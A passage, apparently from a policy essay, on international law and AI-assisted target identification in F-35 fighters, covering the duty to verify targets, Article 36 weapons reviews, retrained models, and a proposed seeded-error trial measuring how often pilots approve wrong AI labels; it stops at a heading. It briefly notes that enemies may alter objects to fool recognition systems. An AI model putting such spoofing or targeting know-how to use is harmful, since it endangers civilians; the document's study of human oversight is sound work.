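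The June text at the UN was a draft from the group's chair and bound no state. Governments that want a broad definition still feared that nominal human approval would be enough to exclude a weapon from it. Others feared that a broad definition would cover homing missiles that their forces already use lawfully. In March 2026 delegates had added an early version of the clause that excludes weapons whose users choose the specific target. The clause reassures governments worried about homing missiles, since a pilot who fires one at a chosen aircraft is plainly outside the definition. It is less reassuring to those that want a broad definition, because the draft has no test for whether the person who chose the target did more than agree to a recommendation.

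## What the law requires of the pilot, and how legal reviewers examine the weapon

US policy requires only that a person select the target, but the law of armed conflict also requires people to check what the target is. Article 57 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, obliges those who plan or decide on an attack to do everything feasible to verify that the target is lawful. A pilot who glances at a red diamond and fires has selected a target under US policy but may still have broken this rule.

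More than 170 states have joined the Protocol. The United States and Israel, which both fly the F-35, have not. But Sari notes that the duty to verify is also customary international law, which binds even states that have not joined.

### Distinction and proportionality

The duty to verify puts into practice the older principle of distinction, which says that attackers may aim only at military objectives, never at civilians or civilian objects. An enemy fighter is a military objective by its nature, while an airliner in ordinary service is a civilian object.

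Even when a target is lawful, proportionality forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage. Suppose the contact in the invented engagement really is an enemy fighter, but is flying close to the airliner. The pilot then has to weigh the danger that the missile will hit the airliner against the value of destroying one fighter. In *New capabilities in warfare* (2012), Backstrom, an engineer, and Henderson, a legal officer in the Australian air force, liken this to comparing apples and oranges, and expect commanders to judge it differently. At the time, they knew of no weapon that checked for civilians near its target before firing. An F-35's display at least shows the pilot other tracks nearby.

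Sari points out that nobody can assess proportionality until someone has verified a specific military target. If the software has labelled the airliner as a fighter, the pilot will count its destruction as a gain and leave its passengers out of the calculation.

### What the duty to verify demands

The duty concerns the object under attack, not its category. Sari gives the example of mobile rocket launchers. They are lawful targets as a class, but this doesn't establish whether the vehicle on a sensor screen is a launcher or a lorry. In the case of Dragomir Milošević, a Bosnian Serb general, appeal judges at the Yugoslavia war crimes tribunal refused to judge attacks by the character of the zones where they took place. By the same reasoning, the presence of enemy fighters off the coast can't justify firing at a particular contact.

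At the conference that drafted the Protocol, Switzerland and Austria argued that only senior commanders could realistically carry out such precautions. Most states now take a broader view. The British military manual extends the responsibility from commanders-in-chief to individual soldiers who open fire on their own initiative. Responsibility depends on whether the person has any discretion in how the attack is carried out.

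The pilot in the invented engagement has that discretion because he or she can fire, wait or turn away. The duty therefore applies even to a pilot who approves every label out of habit. A wingman who obeys the call SHOOT has less discretion, so more of the duty falls on whoever gave the order.

The word "feasible" makes this a duty of effort rather than result. One early draft would have required attackers to "ensure" that they had identified their targets correctly, and Britain objected that such an absolute obligation was unrealistic. Under the final text, attackers must do what is practicable in the circumstances, taking account of humanitarian and military considerations, including the risk to their own forces while they gather more information. A pilot who made every practicable check and still shot down an airliner would not have breached this duty.

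States disagree about how certain an attacker must be. Sari collects several formulations:

| Source | Required certainty |
|---|---|
| Red Cross commentary on the Protocol | Even slight doubt calls for more information |
| France and Spain | Reasonable certainty |
| Norway | More likely than not a lawful target |
| Britain | The target gets the benefit of the doubt only if the doubt is substantial |
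| United States | An honest, good-faith belief, not mere speculation |

In the earlier example of two F-35s with the same faulty library entry, what looked like 90 percent certainty could really be 50 percent. That would fail even Norway's test, but a pilot who had no reason to doubt the higher figure could sincerely believe the evidence was sufficient.

Sari thinks it is misguided to look for one fixed threshold of certainty, because the certainty required depends on both the military advantage and the danger of a mistake. A pilot near a civilian air route would therefore need better evidence than one over a battlefield where no airliner has flown for weeks.

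### Dividing the checks between pilot, aircraft and headquarters

Sari finds four elements in the duty to verify. Someone must gather information, assess its reliability, decide whether the law permits an attack on such an object, and confirm that the object about to be hit is the one checked earlier. Sari calls the last element individuation. He writes about autonomous weapons, but he derives these elements from the duty itself, so they also apply to a crewed fighter.

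In the invented engagement, the work might divide as follows:

| Element | Headquarters and ground staff | Aircraft | Pilot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gathering information | Supply intelligence and the library of radar signals | Collects measurements from sensors and datalinks | Can question the controller or direct a sensor |
| Assessing reliability | Test the library before the flight | Calculates its confidence in the identification | Can compare the label with independent evidence |
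| Legal characterisation | Decide that pilots may attack enemy military aircraft | Checks whether the contact meets the programmed rule | Judges whether this contact falls within the permitted category |
| Fixing on the actual object | Controller can confirm the contact's position | Assigns measurements to a track and follows it | Chooses the track to attack |

Targets are easier to classify legally in air combat than in many attacks on the ground. A fighter is military by nature, whereas a bridge or a warehouse may become a lawful target only because of how the enemy uses it. For this reason, Backstrom and Henderson suggest restricting automatic recognition to objects that are military by nature.

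Reliability is the weak point. Ground staff test the library in advance, and the software measures how well a signal matches it. Neither check shows whether this particular match, beside this air route, can be trusted. Only the pilot and the controller can ask that, and they have about 20 seconds. Denmark's military manual calls for several types of intelligence about a target, preferably independent of one another. Reports from two F-35s with the same library would not be independent.

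The last element fails if the software attaches the fighter's radar signal to the airliner's track. The missile then flies toward the airliner, even though everyone may have verified a real enemy fighter.

#### May a machine do so much of it?

Sari disputes the position of the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) that people may leave technical tasks to machines but must judge the lawfulness of an attack themselves. He argues that technical tasks and legal judgments are hard to separate, and that nothing in Article 57 reserves verification for humans. In his view, a machine may verify a target if it does so well enough. But if a person could feasibly verify the target with more confidence than the machine, the duty requires that person's involvement, other things being equal.

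One objection is that the Protocol sets rules for attackers in cases of doubt, and doubt seems to require a human mind. Sari replies that software which withholds an attack below a set confidence level has the same effect as a person who doubts. This reply depends on the software's confidence estimates being accurate. If training has led a model to misclassify an airliner's radar as a fighter's, it may do so with 99 percent confidence, and the software will then not withhold the attack.

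### When the pilot may rely on the label

Backstrom and Henderson consider an operator who sees an icon marking a hostile target. They argue that human oversight is legally useful only if the operator does more than approve the software's analysis, for example by considering the data separately or looking for civilians near the target.

They also compare two imaginary displays. On one, the operator sees likely targets and can call up all the raw information, such as images and intercepted conversations. The other shows only the software's conclusions, such as a vehicle symbol with a 75 percent match to a certain colonel's body and a 90 percent match to his voice. The F-35's red diamond is closer to the second display, though it may not show the percentages.

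They do not conclude that an attack based on a label alone is always unlawful, and the feasibility standard suggests that it isn't. It depends on what else the pilot could have done in the 20 seconds:

- If the controller is free and has separate radar data, a DECLARE call could expose the error. A pilot who skips it has probably not done everything feasible.
- If the controller doesn't answer and the pilot can't turn away safely, relying on a well-tested label may be lawful, since any delay could be fatal.
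- If the pilot can turn away at little cost, doing so to gain time is itself a feasible precaution.
- If the squadron learned that morning that some airliners carry a similar radar, the label is no longer a reasonable basis for firing without further evidence.

Military lawyers could disagree about any of these cases. In the case of Radovan Karadžić, the wartime Bosnian Serb leader, the appeal judges' test was whether the attacker could reasonably have believed that the object was a military one, given the circumstances and the information available.

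Under this test, a pilot who merely approves the machine's recommendation, and would have fired at any contact the software labeled hostile, may still act lawfully if the software was well tested and no better check was feasible. A pilot who thinks hard about whether to attack has made a decision, but may have broken the law by neglecting an easy check on the contact's identity.

Self-defence has a different basis. Backstrom and Henderson write that armed forces teach their members they may return fire at an unidentified attacker, because the threat justifies the response regardless of who the attacker is. The contact in the invented engagement has not attacked, so the pilot still needs to identify it. Someone directing an uncrewed wingman from a distance can seldom invoke personal self-defence, because an attack on the drone endangers nobody aboard.

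### When others have verified the target

A pilot sent to bomb a building usually relies on work that others did days or weeks earlier. Under NATO's procedure for planned attacks, staff vet the target and a commander approves it before the pilot takes off with coordinates and perhaps a photograph.

This process gives people time for checks that would be impossible in a 20-second air engagement. But they are checking a description of the target, which may go out of date. Sari notes that the Danish and Norwegian manuals require staff to keep reassessing a target until the attack, even if it is on an approved target list. The British manual gives the example of an enemy headquarters that stops being a military objective once the unit moves elsewhere.

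The pilot can confirm that the building below matches the photograph, but often can't see what people use it for. It may have become a school since someone put it on the target list. In air combat, by contrast, correctly identifying a contact as an enemy fighter largely settles whether it is a lawful target.

#### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war against Iran, a US strike hit a primary school in the town of Minab. *Pentagon Report* (Turse, 2026) attributes the strike to a US "targeting error" and puts the death toll at 175 or more. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026) identifies the weapons as two Tomahawk cruise missiles. No pilot released them, so the strike is evidence only about the checks people made beforehand.

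Most public information about those checks comes from press reports that cite unnamed officials. *Probe Reveals Reason for US Bombing of Iranian Girls School*, a forum repost of an article by the Russian broadcaster RT, summarises one such report by Bloomberg. According to this account, a US intelligence analyst discovered in 2019 that a site listed as an Iranian naval facility was a primary school. The analyst recorded this in a digital tool that was not connected to the official target database, so the correction never reached the commanders. If so, the people who approved the target lacked information that the analyst had already recorded.

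The role of AI is less clear. Focus, a Ukrainian news outlet, reports that the Pentagon used the AI-enabled Maven system along with outdated data and satellite images. Erfan, also summarising Bloomberg, lists over-reliance on AI, staffing cuts and old intelligence among the causes, though the headline gives AI as the only cause. These accounts do not establish whether Maven proposed the school as a target or how closely anyone examined it before approving the strike.

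The Pentagon has not released the findings of its investigation into the Iran school strike. Members of Congress demanded them in July (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*). The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike* relays a CNN report that the military also delayed a related intelligence review.

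If a pilot had bombed the same site using the same database, final human approval would probably have made no difference unless the pilot recognised from the air that it was a school.

### Does a clearer picture raise the standard?

If feasibility depends on the circumstances, better equipment should make more precautions feasible. Davit Khachatryan makes this argument in the Lieber Institute's *Clarity and Consequence* (2025), an article about Fury, an uncrewed wingman built by Anduril. Such aircraft could fly ahead, draw enemy fire and send back sensor data, which would give the pilot a clearer view of the situation and more time.

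Khachatryan reasons that uncertainty makes mistakes more likely but also limits what the law can require of the attacker. When machines remove some of the uncertainty, the pilot can notice and check more, so an error that was once excusable may become a failure of diligence. He calls this the accountability paradox, because the technology that helps pilots comply with the law also leaves them with fewer excuses.

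The argument follows from the wording of Article 57, and it seems right for a pilot who receives new evidence. If a wingman sends back a sharp infrared image of an airliner, a pilot who fires without looking at it can't use the limits of an older radar as an excuse. The argument also seems right for a pilot who has an extra minute because the wingman has drawn the enemy's fire.

The argument for demanding more of an F-35 pilot than of an F-16 pilot is weaker when the F-35 pilot's picture is clearer only because software has hidden a conflict between sensors. The F-16 pilot would have seen that conflict, so it would be unfair to hold the F-35 pilot to a higher standard in identifying the target.

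In that situation, the higher standard should apply mainly to people on the ground. A state that can collect and combine so much information can usually find a way to show its pilots when the sources conflict. Sari cites the legal scholar Kimberley Trapp, who reads the Protocol as requiring states to develop ways to gather such information, in proportion to their resources.

Khachatryan recognises that pilots may trust a wingman too much because it has worked well before, and that jamming or deception could corrupt its reports. A pilot might then be blamed for missing a fault in a system meant to make errors easier to avoid. He therefore wants the aircraft to keep a tamper-evident record of the software version, the sensor data the pilot received, any warnings, and any override or hesitation by the pilot. The record could protect a pilot whose display gave no sign of trouble and expose one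 who ignored a warning.

### Who may answer for a wrong shot

Backstrom and Henderson write that a state may be liable for a breach of international law, while the commander who authorised the weapon, the person who used it, or both may face criminal charges. They stress that someone who could be liable is not necessarily guilty, because accidents happen in war.

The case against the pilot would be strongest if he or she had heard the controller report an airliner and fired anyway. Under the statute of the International Criminal Court, the relevant war crime is intentionally directing an attack against civilians or civilian objects. A pilot who sincerely but carelessly believed the target was a fighter would normally not be guilty of this crime. A national court-martial could still punish the carelessness as negligence or disobedience of orders.

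A pilot may have acted reasonably on a label that the commander should never have let the squadron rely on. For example, the commander might have known that the library confused two types of radar and sent the patrol out without a warning, or might have allowed crews to treat a datalink identity as a declaration near a busy air route. Sari cites the committee that reviewed NATO's 1999 bombing of Yugoslavia, which concluded that commanders must set up an effective system for gathering intelligence and direct their forces to use the available technical means to identify targets.

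A state is responsible for the conduct of its armed forces, so it may have broken the law even if no individual committed a crime. This matters especially when many people each made a small mistake. But if everyone took all feasible precautions and the error was undetectable, the state has not breached the duty to verify, although it may choose to compensate the families. The UN draft on autonomous weapons also states that nobody can transfer responsibility to a machine.

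Finding the right person may be difficult. Backstrom and Henderson, citing US experience, say that no single programme manager is responsible for how a group of connected systems performs. One red diamond might depend on Lockheed Martin's software, a national laboratory's library, another aircraft's measurements and a squadron's rule. Each may have passed its own tests without anyone having tested them together.

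### The legal weapons review

The law also requires a check long before the flight. Under Article 36 of the Protocol, a state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon, means or method of warfare must determine whether its use would break international law "in some or all circumstances".

#### Who conducts it

The Protocol doesn't prescribe a review procedure. According to Buchan (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Article 36 Legal Review*, some states have standing committees, while others could leave the review to one official or even to a commander with a legal adviser. He doubts that commanders in the field would have the expertise to review complex AI. Reviewers need to be lawyers who understand the weapon well, and they need help from engineers.

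The ICRC's *Legal Review of New Weapons* notes that some states outside the Protocol also review their weapons. The United States does so as a matter of policy and denies that Article 36 is customary law. States that buy a weapon must conduct their own review and can't rely on the seller's assurances or another state's findings. Britain, Italy and the Netherlands have joined the Protocol, so each must review the F-35, even though it was designed in the United States.

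#### Whether identification software counts

A review of the missile alone would miss the software that shows the pilot where to aim it. According to Buchan, a weapon system includes any sensor or software that is integral to carrying out attacks. The term "means of warfare" is broader and also covers equipment that is not itself a weapon but directly affects a force's ability to attack.

Buchan applies this to Lavender and Gospel, two Israeli AI systems that suggested people and buildings to bomb in Gaza. He concludes that both are means of warfare and need review because they inform the choice of targets, even though humans made the final decisions. The same reasoning would cover the F-35's identification software, including the Project Overwatch model, but not a navigation program.

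The distinction matters more in the United States, which reviews weapons and weapon systems but not means of warfare in general. The F-35's fusion software would probably count as part of the aircraft's weapon system. A ground-based tool that labels new radar signals for the aircraft's model might not be reviewed, even though its mistakes would affect the information the pilot receives.

#### Evidence and conditions

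Reviewers may ask for technical specifications, test results, computer models and details of how engineers trained an AI system. Buchan lists four reasons why this evidence may not settle the matter for AI:

- Developers can't always explain why a model gives a particular answer, so a good test record may owe more to luck than to sound design.
- The training data may be incomplete, artificial or biased, which makes the model unpredictable in new surroundings.
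- A system that goes on learning may start to behave in ways that nobody tested.
- An enemy may tamper with the system, or change an object's appearance to fool it. Buchan's example is a school bus altered so that the system takes it for a military vehicle.

If the engineers can't resolve these problems, the reviewer may reject the system or limit its use. Buchan imagines an armed robotic vehicle that reliably distinguishes combatants from civilians when it moves slowly in good weather, but not when it drives fast over rough ground in bad weather. The reviewer could approve it and give commanders a list of the conditions in which it works. Those conditions would then go into the rules of engagement.

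For the F-35, a reviewer might forbid pilots from relying on the AI's label alone within a certain distance of a civilian air route, or require a second identification that doesn't use the same library. Such a condition is useful only if crews can meet it in time.

Reviewers assess a weapon's normal or expected use, not every possible misuse. If experiments or training flights show that most pilots approve every label when they have 20 seconds, that behavior is part of the expected use. The reviewer should then assess the software on that basis, even if the manufacturer argues that these pilots are misusing the system.

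### How reliable the recognition must be

Backstrom and Henderson explain why a single reliability figure can mislead a lawyer. A 95 percent success rate may be acceptable if it measures how often a bomb explodes, but if it measures how often an autonomous weapon chooses lawful targets, one attack in 20 hits an unlawful target.

They also work through a case in which a 90 percent match with known enemy characteristics has reliably confirmed targets in the past, and a new contact matches at 81 percent. The reviewer could lower the threshold, which would let the system recognise more enemies but also misidentify more civilians. Raising it would have the opposite effect.

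The system must also allow for measurement uncertainty. If a rule requires 95 percent and the measurement could be off by one percentage point, the system needs a reading of at least 96. If it could be off by ten points, no reading would be high enough, because even 100 percent might really be 90. In that case, Backstrom and Henderson would let the system alert a person or another sensor, but not release a weapon autonomously.

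Legal reviewers accept more false alarms from recognition software if a human reviews each target independently. This is reasonable if the human catches enough of them. Suppose an older version of the software wrongly labels 4 airliners in every 1,000 as hostile, while a newer version recognises more enemy fighters but mislabels 10 airliners in 1,000. If pilots catch three quarters of the newer version's errors, as the pilot who checked did in the earlier example, 2.5 would get through on average. If they approve whatever the software recommends, all 10 would.

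If a reviewer accepts the newer version because a pilot makes the final decision, they therefore need evidence about the pilot as well as the software. Backstrom and Henderson want lawyers to turn such concerns into requirements that engineers can test. "A human approves each attack" would be a poor requirement, because a person who approves everything satisfies it. A better one would set the minimum share of wrong labels that pilots must reject in realistic conditions.

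Legal reviewers should examine the interface too. Backstrom and Henderson warn that large amounts of data can overwhelm an operator. They suggest that software recommend releasing a weapon only when no civilian objects are near the target. Otherwise, it could show how to hit the target without advising whether to do so, to make clear that the operator must still judge whether to attack. A pilot would need to tell these two messages apart at a glance.

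Backstrom and Henderson note that a manufacturer may refuse to disclose enough about encrypted proprietary software for the buyer to judge its reliability. They propose that lawyers supply clear criteria and that people with access to the secret data report whether the weapon meets them. The buyer would then learn the result without seeing the algorithm, but would have to trust whoever ran the tests. Where it is too expensive to test the weapon enough to be confident in it, they recommend limiting its approved uses until experience in the field provides the missing evidence.

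### Software retrained between flights

A review that takes months can't keep pace with a model that engineers retrain in minutes, as they did in Project Overwatch. Whether such an update requires a new legal review depends on when an existing system becomes "new" under Article 36.

Buchan would require a new review after a material change, and he judges case by case whether a change is material. He would count modifying defensive software so that it can pursue an attacker into the attacker's own network, but not making a drone lighter to save fuel. On this view, states do not have to review an AI system continuously, although Australia plans to extend its reviews of autonomous weapons across their whole life cycle. Britain has described a stricter test, under which any change in a system's use or capability leads to further review.

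Khachatryan proposes more specific triggers for autonomous wingmen. These include changes to the built-in software, new training data and unexpected behaviour in the field. Applied to an F-35, the two approaches might give these results:

| Change between flights | Material change (Buchan) | Specific triggers (Khachatryan) |
|---|---|---|
| Engineers correct a spelling mistake on the display | No | Possibly, if it requires a new software version |
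| Engineers retrain the model to recognise a new enemy radar | Arguable | Yes |
| Commanders let the model's label satisfy the rule for declaring a contact hostile | Probably yes | Not necessarily, if the software stays the same |

The middle case is the hardest. Retraining may change how the model treats radars it could already identify, including civilian ones. Yet it could also be treated as a routine update, because ground staff already add new radars to the library without redesigning the aircraft. A good measure of whether the change is material is therefore how it affects which contacts turn red, not how much data or code the engineers changed. The engineers have to run tests to know this effect.

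The last row shows a gap in a rule that depends only on software versions. An order that lets pilots fire on the basis of the model's label gives the model much more influence even if its software hasn't changed, so legal reviewers need to hear about changes in orders as well as in code.

A practical solution would be for lawyers to approve the retraining process in advance, with limits. Engineers could load an updated model for the next flight if it still recognised a fixed set of known emitters and did not mislabel a set of civilian radars. A model that failed either test or added a new function would need a full review. While crews were still gaining experience with a newly learned radar, the model could mark its source only as a suspect. The contact would stay a yellow square until other evidence confirmed it.

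This would delay the use of new labels, which could be dangerous because an unfamiliar enemy radar might belong to an aircraft about to attack. The military case for fast retraining is strongest where testers have the fewest examples. A commander might reasonably accept a less certain label as a reason to take evasive action but not as grounds to fire.

### Secrecy and the few states that review

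Britain, Norway, Belgium and the Netherlands all fly the F-35 and are known to have procedures for reviewing weapons, but states usually classify the reviews themselves. Outsiders therefore can't normally learn whether a state has reviewed the F-35's identification software, what evidence it examined or what conditions it imposed. A state may have met its duty without publishing a review, but outsiders can't confirm that it did.

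Buchan, citing The Strategist's 2019 article *Keeping up with conflict*, reports that fewer than 20 countries are known to conduct reviews. The number may have risen since, and some states may review weapons without announcing it. Even so, the known reviewers are a small fraction of the more than 170 parties to the Protocol. Because they are so few and most of their work is secret, a state has little opportunity to compare its standards with those of others.

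Some governments have become more open about how they conduct reviews. Australia published a guide to its process in 2024, and France has proposed that states exchange information about their procedures and agree on best practices. A published procedure shows outsiders which questions reviewers are supposed to ask, but not how they answered them for a particular aircraft.

States could disclose more about their weapon reviews without helping an enemy. They could say whether the review covered the identification software as well as the missile, whether testers measured how often pilots rejected wrong labels, and which changes would require a new review. They could keep the radar library and exact error rates secret. Parliaments and allied commanders would then at least know whether anyone had tested the pilot's part in the identification.

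## How testers can measure whether the pilot controls the release

A legal reviewer needs a test to find out how often pilots reject wrong labels. US Department of Defense Directive 3000.09 already requires rigorous software checks and realistic trials for both semi-autonomous and autonomous weapons. Semi-autonomous weapons are exempt from senior review but not from these tests, so the tests apply to an F-35 whose pilot selects every target.

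### What the policy requires

Testers have to show that a weapon works as expected in realistic surroundings, against an enemy who adapts, and that failures are acceptably rare. The directive's glossary lists human error and "faulty human-machine interaction" among the causes of failure, alongside software bugs, jamming and decoys. The directive deals mainly with unintended engagements, meaning the use of force against people or objects that commanders or operators did not intend to target. If a pilot approves a false label and shoots down an airliner, that is a failure in this sense, even if all the equipment worked.

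The requirement is vaguer about the pilot's judgement. Before the military fields an autonomous weapon that needs senior review, officials must verify that its controls, training and doctrine "have been demonstrated to allow" people to exercise appropriate judgement. Testers could meet this standard by showing that operators are able to refuse, without finding out whether they do. Semi-autonomous weapons do not need this check by senior officials, but the services must still certify that they have trained operators to exercise judgement.

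The directive sets no limit on how many wrong targets an operator may approve. Under it, the under secretary for research and engineering oversees the metrics for developmental testing, DOT&E oversees the standards for operational testing, and the chief digital and AI officer issues guidance on testing AI. A pass mark for pilots would have to come from one of these offices or from the service that buys the aircraft.

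### What the F-35's testers have measured

For the F-35's main operational test, crews flew 89 missions in the open air and 64 in the Joint Simulation Environment. According to DOT&E, F-35 pilots in this simulator use the aircraft's full controls and displays inside domes that show the outside view. Other pilots fly the enemy aircraft, and controllers can take part. British and Dutch squadrons also joined the open-air flights.

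DOT&E writes that pilots escorting or clearing the way for other aircraft must positively identify contacts as hostile, neutral or friendly. Its published list of critical measures for air combat includes how many enemy aircraft got through, how far away the F-35s destroyed them and how many F-35s were lost, but not how many friendly or civilian aircraft pilots attacked by mistake. The Pentagon blacked out much of DOT&E's report, so testers may have counted such mistakes elsewhere in it.

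Pilots also rated how usable the displays were and how hard they had worked, from 1 (nothing to do) to 7 (overloaded). Like the survey question about combat identification, these ratings measure what pilots perceived. Pilots could rate a display as excellent because it makes approving a target very easy, even when the target is wrong.

Some of the trials were poor tests of identification. In several defensive missions, F/A-18s flew on both sides, so a pilot who recognised the type still wouldn't know whose aircraft it was. The trials of support for ground troops put pilots under "no time pressure to succeed", which DOT&E considered a significant limitation.

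The public parts of the report describe no trial in which testers planted wrong identifications and counted how many the pilots approved. Researchers have run such experiments on students, cadets and the public, but the tasks were simple and in many of the experiments the adviser was wrong half the time. The F-35's testers have the pilots and equipment for a more realistic version. In open-air flights they already show pilots simulated missiles as tracks on the normal cockpit displays, and planting a false identity in a simulator should be no harder.

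### A trial with seeded errors

A seeded error is a wrong recommendation planted in a test to see whether the operator catches it. A trial built around such errors could run as follows:

1. Before the first mission, testers set two pass marks: the largest share of wrong recommendations that pilots may approve, and the smallest share of correct ones that they must approve. With only the limit on wrong approvals, a pilot who never fired would pass.
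2. They recruit pilots from ordinary squadrons. The simulator trials in 2023 used a mixture of operational and contractor pilots, all with F-35 experience. Contractors may know the software unusually well, so testers should analyse their results separately.
3. They build missions with a realistic workload, including human opponents, few missiles, a controller who has other calls to answer, and contacts that will be able to shoot first after about 20 seconds.
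4. They make most recommendations correct and choose at random which ones will be wrong. Each wrong one has a twin in another mission, with the same range, speed and red diamond, but with a real enemy fighter behind the symbol.
5. They keep the controllers and opponents from knowing which labels are false, because a controller who knew might sound more insistent.
6. They have a comparison group fly the same missions without the software's labels.

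The errors should be of several kinds, because a pilot who is good at catching one may miss another:

- *A faulty library entry.* An airliner's radar matches the entry for an enemy fighter. The controller may know that an airliner is due there.
- *A signal on the wrong track.* The software attaches a fighter's radar signal to a nearby airliner. The airliner's steady course along its route might make the pilot suspicious.
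- *A silent friend.* A friendly aircraft with a broken transponder turns red. Another crew may know where it is.
- *False agreement.* A second F-35 confirms the label from the same faulty library. The pilot has to realise that this adds no evidence.
- *An omission.* An enemy fighter stays a yellow square, and the pilot has to notice the threat without a prompt.
- *A bad attack on a real enemy.* The label is right, but an airliner is flying just behind the fighter. This tests the judgement about whether to attack.

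Testers should also include a few errors that no pilot could detect from the cockpit, and report them separately. Otherwise they might blame pilots for faults that only engineers can fix.

#### Why a comparison group matters

Suppose pilots with labels fire at 96 percent of the enemy fighters and 40 percent of the airliners that the software has mislabelled. In the same missions, pilots without labels fire at 80 percent of the fighters and 10 percent of the airliners. Responsiveness is then 0.56 with the labels and 0.70 without them. In this invented example, the labels lead pilots to attack more enemy fighters but also more airliners.

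If the comparison group had also fired at 40 percent of the airliners, something in the scene other than the label, such as the airliners' course, would have misled both groups. The comparison is imperfect because F-35 pilots have trained with labels and may do unusually badly without them.

Testers could also give some pilots 60 seconds instead of 20. Hobbs and Li describe a human in the loop as someone who has time to evaluate a recommended action before approving it. If pilots catch many more errors with more time, then 20 seconds is too short to meet that description. If they catch no more, they probably lack useful evidence or aren't looking for it.

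To test the decision to attack, testers can keep the label correct and change the circumstances. In one version of a mission the pilot has six missiles and the contact is approaching. In another the pilot has one missile and the contact is turning for home. If pilots fire at the same rate in both, they probably aren't weighing these facts.

### What each measure can show

| What testers record | What it can show | What it can't show |
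|---|---|---|
| Releases | Whether pilots approve wrong recommendations less often than correct ones | Why they approved them |
| Refusals | Whether pilots use their authority to hold fire | Whether the pilot spotted the error or was only cautious or busy |
| Time from label to release | Whether there was time for a check, such as a radio call | Whether the pilot thought about it, since a quick release may follow a careful plan |
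| Information consulted, from radio calls, sensor requests and eye movements | Whether the pilot looked at evidence that could expose the error | Whether that evidence affected the decision |
| Reasons given afterwards | What the pilot believed and was worried about | Whether the pilot remembers correctly |

Testers need to examine the pilot's decision to fire or refuse together with the pilot's questions to the controller and stated reasons. If the system labels an airliner as hostile, a pilot who asks the controller about the label, refuses to fire, and says the answer raised doubts has very probably caught the error. A pilot who refuses because another aircraft was in the way has spared the airliner by luck. Both count as refusals, so the release figures alone would overstate how well pilots detect errors.

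In a seeded trial, testers know how many recommendations are wrong, so they know what the approval rate should be. If 100 of 1,000 recommendations are wrong, a perfect pilot approves 900. A pilot who approves 970 must have approved at least 70 of the wrong ones. A high approval rate by itself proves nothing, as the earlier comparison of three pilots showed.

### How many seeded errors are enough

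Suppose that pilots approve 5 percent of wrong recommendations. The chance that they catch any one seeded error is then 0.95, and the chance that they catch all of *n* independent errors is 0.95 to the power *n*:

- 0.95⁵⁸ = 0.051
- 0.95⁵⁹ = 0.048

If pilots catch all 59 errors, testers can say with 95 percent confidence that pilots wrongly approve fewer than 5 percent of such errors. Pilots who wrongly approve 5 percent or more would catch all 59 less than one time in 20. With fewer than 59 errors, even a perfect score would not give testers that confidence.

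For a limit of 1 percent, the testers need 299 errors, since 0.99²⁹⁹ is just below 0.05. As a rule of thumb, the number needed is about three divided by the limit.

A test that requires a perfect score will also fail many good pilots. A pilot who wrongly approves only 2 percent of errors will still miss at least one of 59 about 70 percent of the time. Testers can fail fewer good pilots by planting more errors and allowing some misses. One miss in 93 errors, or two in 124, supports the same claim about the 5 percent limit as no misses in 59. Testers need to choose the number of errors beforehand, because if they keep adding errors until the result looks good, they will pass pilots who should fail.

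Testers can still use a failed test to estimate how often pilots approve wrong recommendations. If pilots approve 15 of 59, the best estimate is 25 percent, with a 95 percent confidence interval of roughly 15 to 38 percent. Commanders could use that range to decide how far pilots may rely on the label near an air route.

#### Why one pilot can't take the test 59 times

These calculations assume that the errors are independent, meaning that catching one makes the pilots no more likely to catch the next. Repeated trials on one pilot are not independent, because a careful pilot tends to be careful every time.

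Suppose that nine in ten pilots catch every error and the tenth approves everything. Across the force, pilots approve 10 percent of wrong recommendations, which is twice the limit. The chance that the test misses this depends on how many pilots take part:

| How testers collect the results | Chance of a perfect score |
|---|---|
| 1 pilot faces 59 errors | 90% |
| 10 pilots face 6 errors each | 35% |
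| 59 pilots face 1 error each | 0.2% |

The single pilot's perfect score is good evidence about that pilot but almost none about other pilots. It may be misleading even about that pilot, because someone who has caught one planted error will look for others.

Pilots who fly together aren't independent either. The F-35s in a flight of four share tracks, and their pilots talk by radio, so when one pilot spots a false label, the other three soon know. Testers should usually count this as one result, not four.

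The test would need many missions, but a feasible number. According to DOT&E's *F-35 Joint Strike Fighter (JSF)* for fiscal year 2023, testers began and finished the 64 simulator missions within a single month. Seeding 59 errors, one per mission, would take about as many missions. If four pilots each handled five recommendations per mission, 5 percent of the recommendations would be wrong. Lowering that share to 2 percent, while still seeding 59 errors, would take nearly 150 missions.

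Finding enough different crews may be harder than finding simulator time. The US Air Force planned a second site in Nevada, with up to 12 F-35 cockpits, which could help by reaching more squadrons.

The planted errors also have to vary. If testers planted the same faulty library entry 59 times, they would learn how well pilots catch that fault but little about how well they catch others.

### Objections to the trial

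#### Pilots will expect the errors

Pilots who know that a test contains planted errors will check more than they would in combat. Testers can reduce this effect by hiding a few errors in routine simulator training, without telling pilots which sessions contain them. They can also compare how often pilots miss the first error they meet with how often they miss later ones. If pilots miss many first errors and few later ones, the first-error results are the better guide to how they would behave in combat. Testers should also keep scores out of pilots' personnel files, since a pilot worried about promotion may hold fire too readily.

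Pilots will still be somewhat more alert during a test than on a routine patrol, so a failure is more informative than a pass. Pilots who approve a third of the wrong labels while looking for traps will probably do no better when they aren't looking. If they catch every wrong label, testers learn that pilots can do so when alert, but the same pilots may not do so after many uneventful patrols.

#### Errors in combat are rarer and stranger

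The trial measures how often pilots approve an error once it has occurred, and engineers have to measure separately how often the software makes one. Multiplying the two rates gives the rate of wrong attacks. If the software mislabels one contact in 1,000 and pilots approve half of the wrong labels, they will wrongly attack one contact in 2,000. But pilots may be less careful when errors are rare, and no affordable trial can reproduce months of correct labels before the first mistake.

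Strange errors are harder to allow for, because testers can plant only faults that someone has thought of. A simulator also leaves out things that its designers don't know about. The F-35 programme certified its simulator as ready for operational testing with 65 known deficiencies. DOT&E warns against extending the simulator's results to more advanced threats or harder conditions than those it was validated for.

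Testers can collect real faults from training flights and laboratories and ask outsiders to invent others. If pilots catch the invented faults about as well as the real ones, there is some reason to hope they would also catch one that nobody foresaw. The 95 percent confidence still applies only to faults like those in the sample, no matter how many the testers plant.

#### The software will have changed

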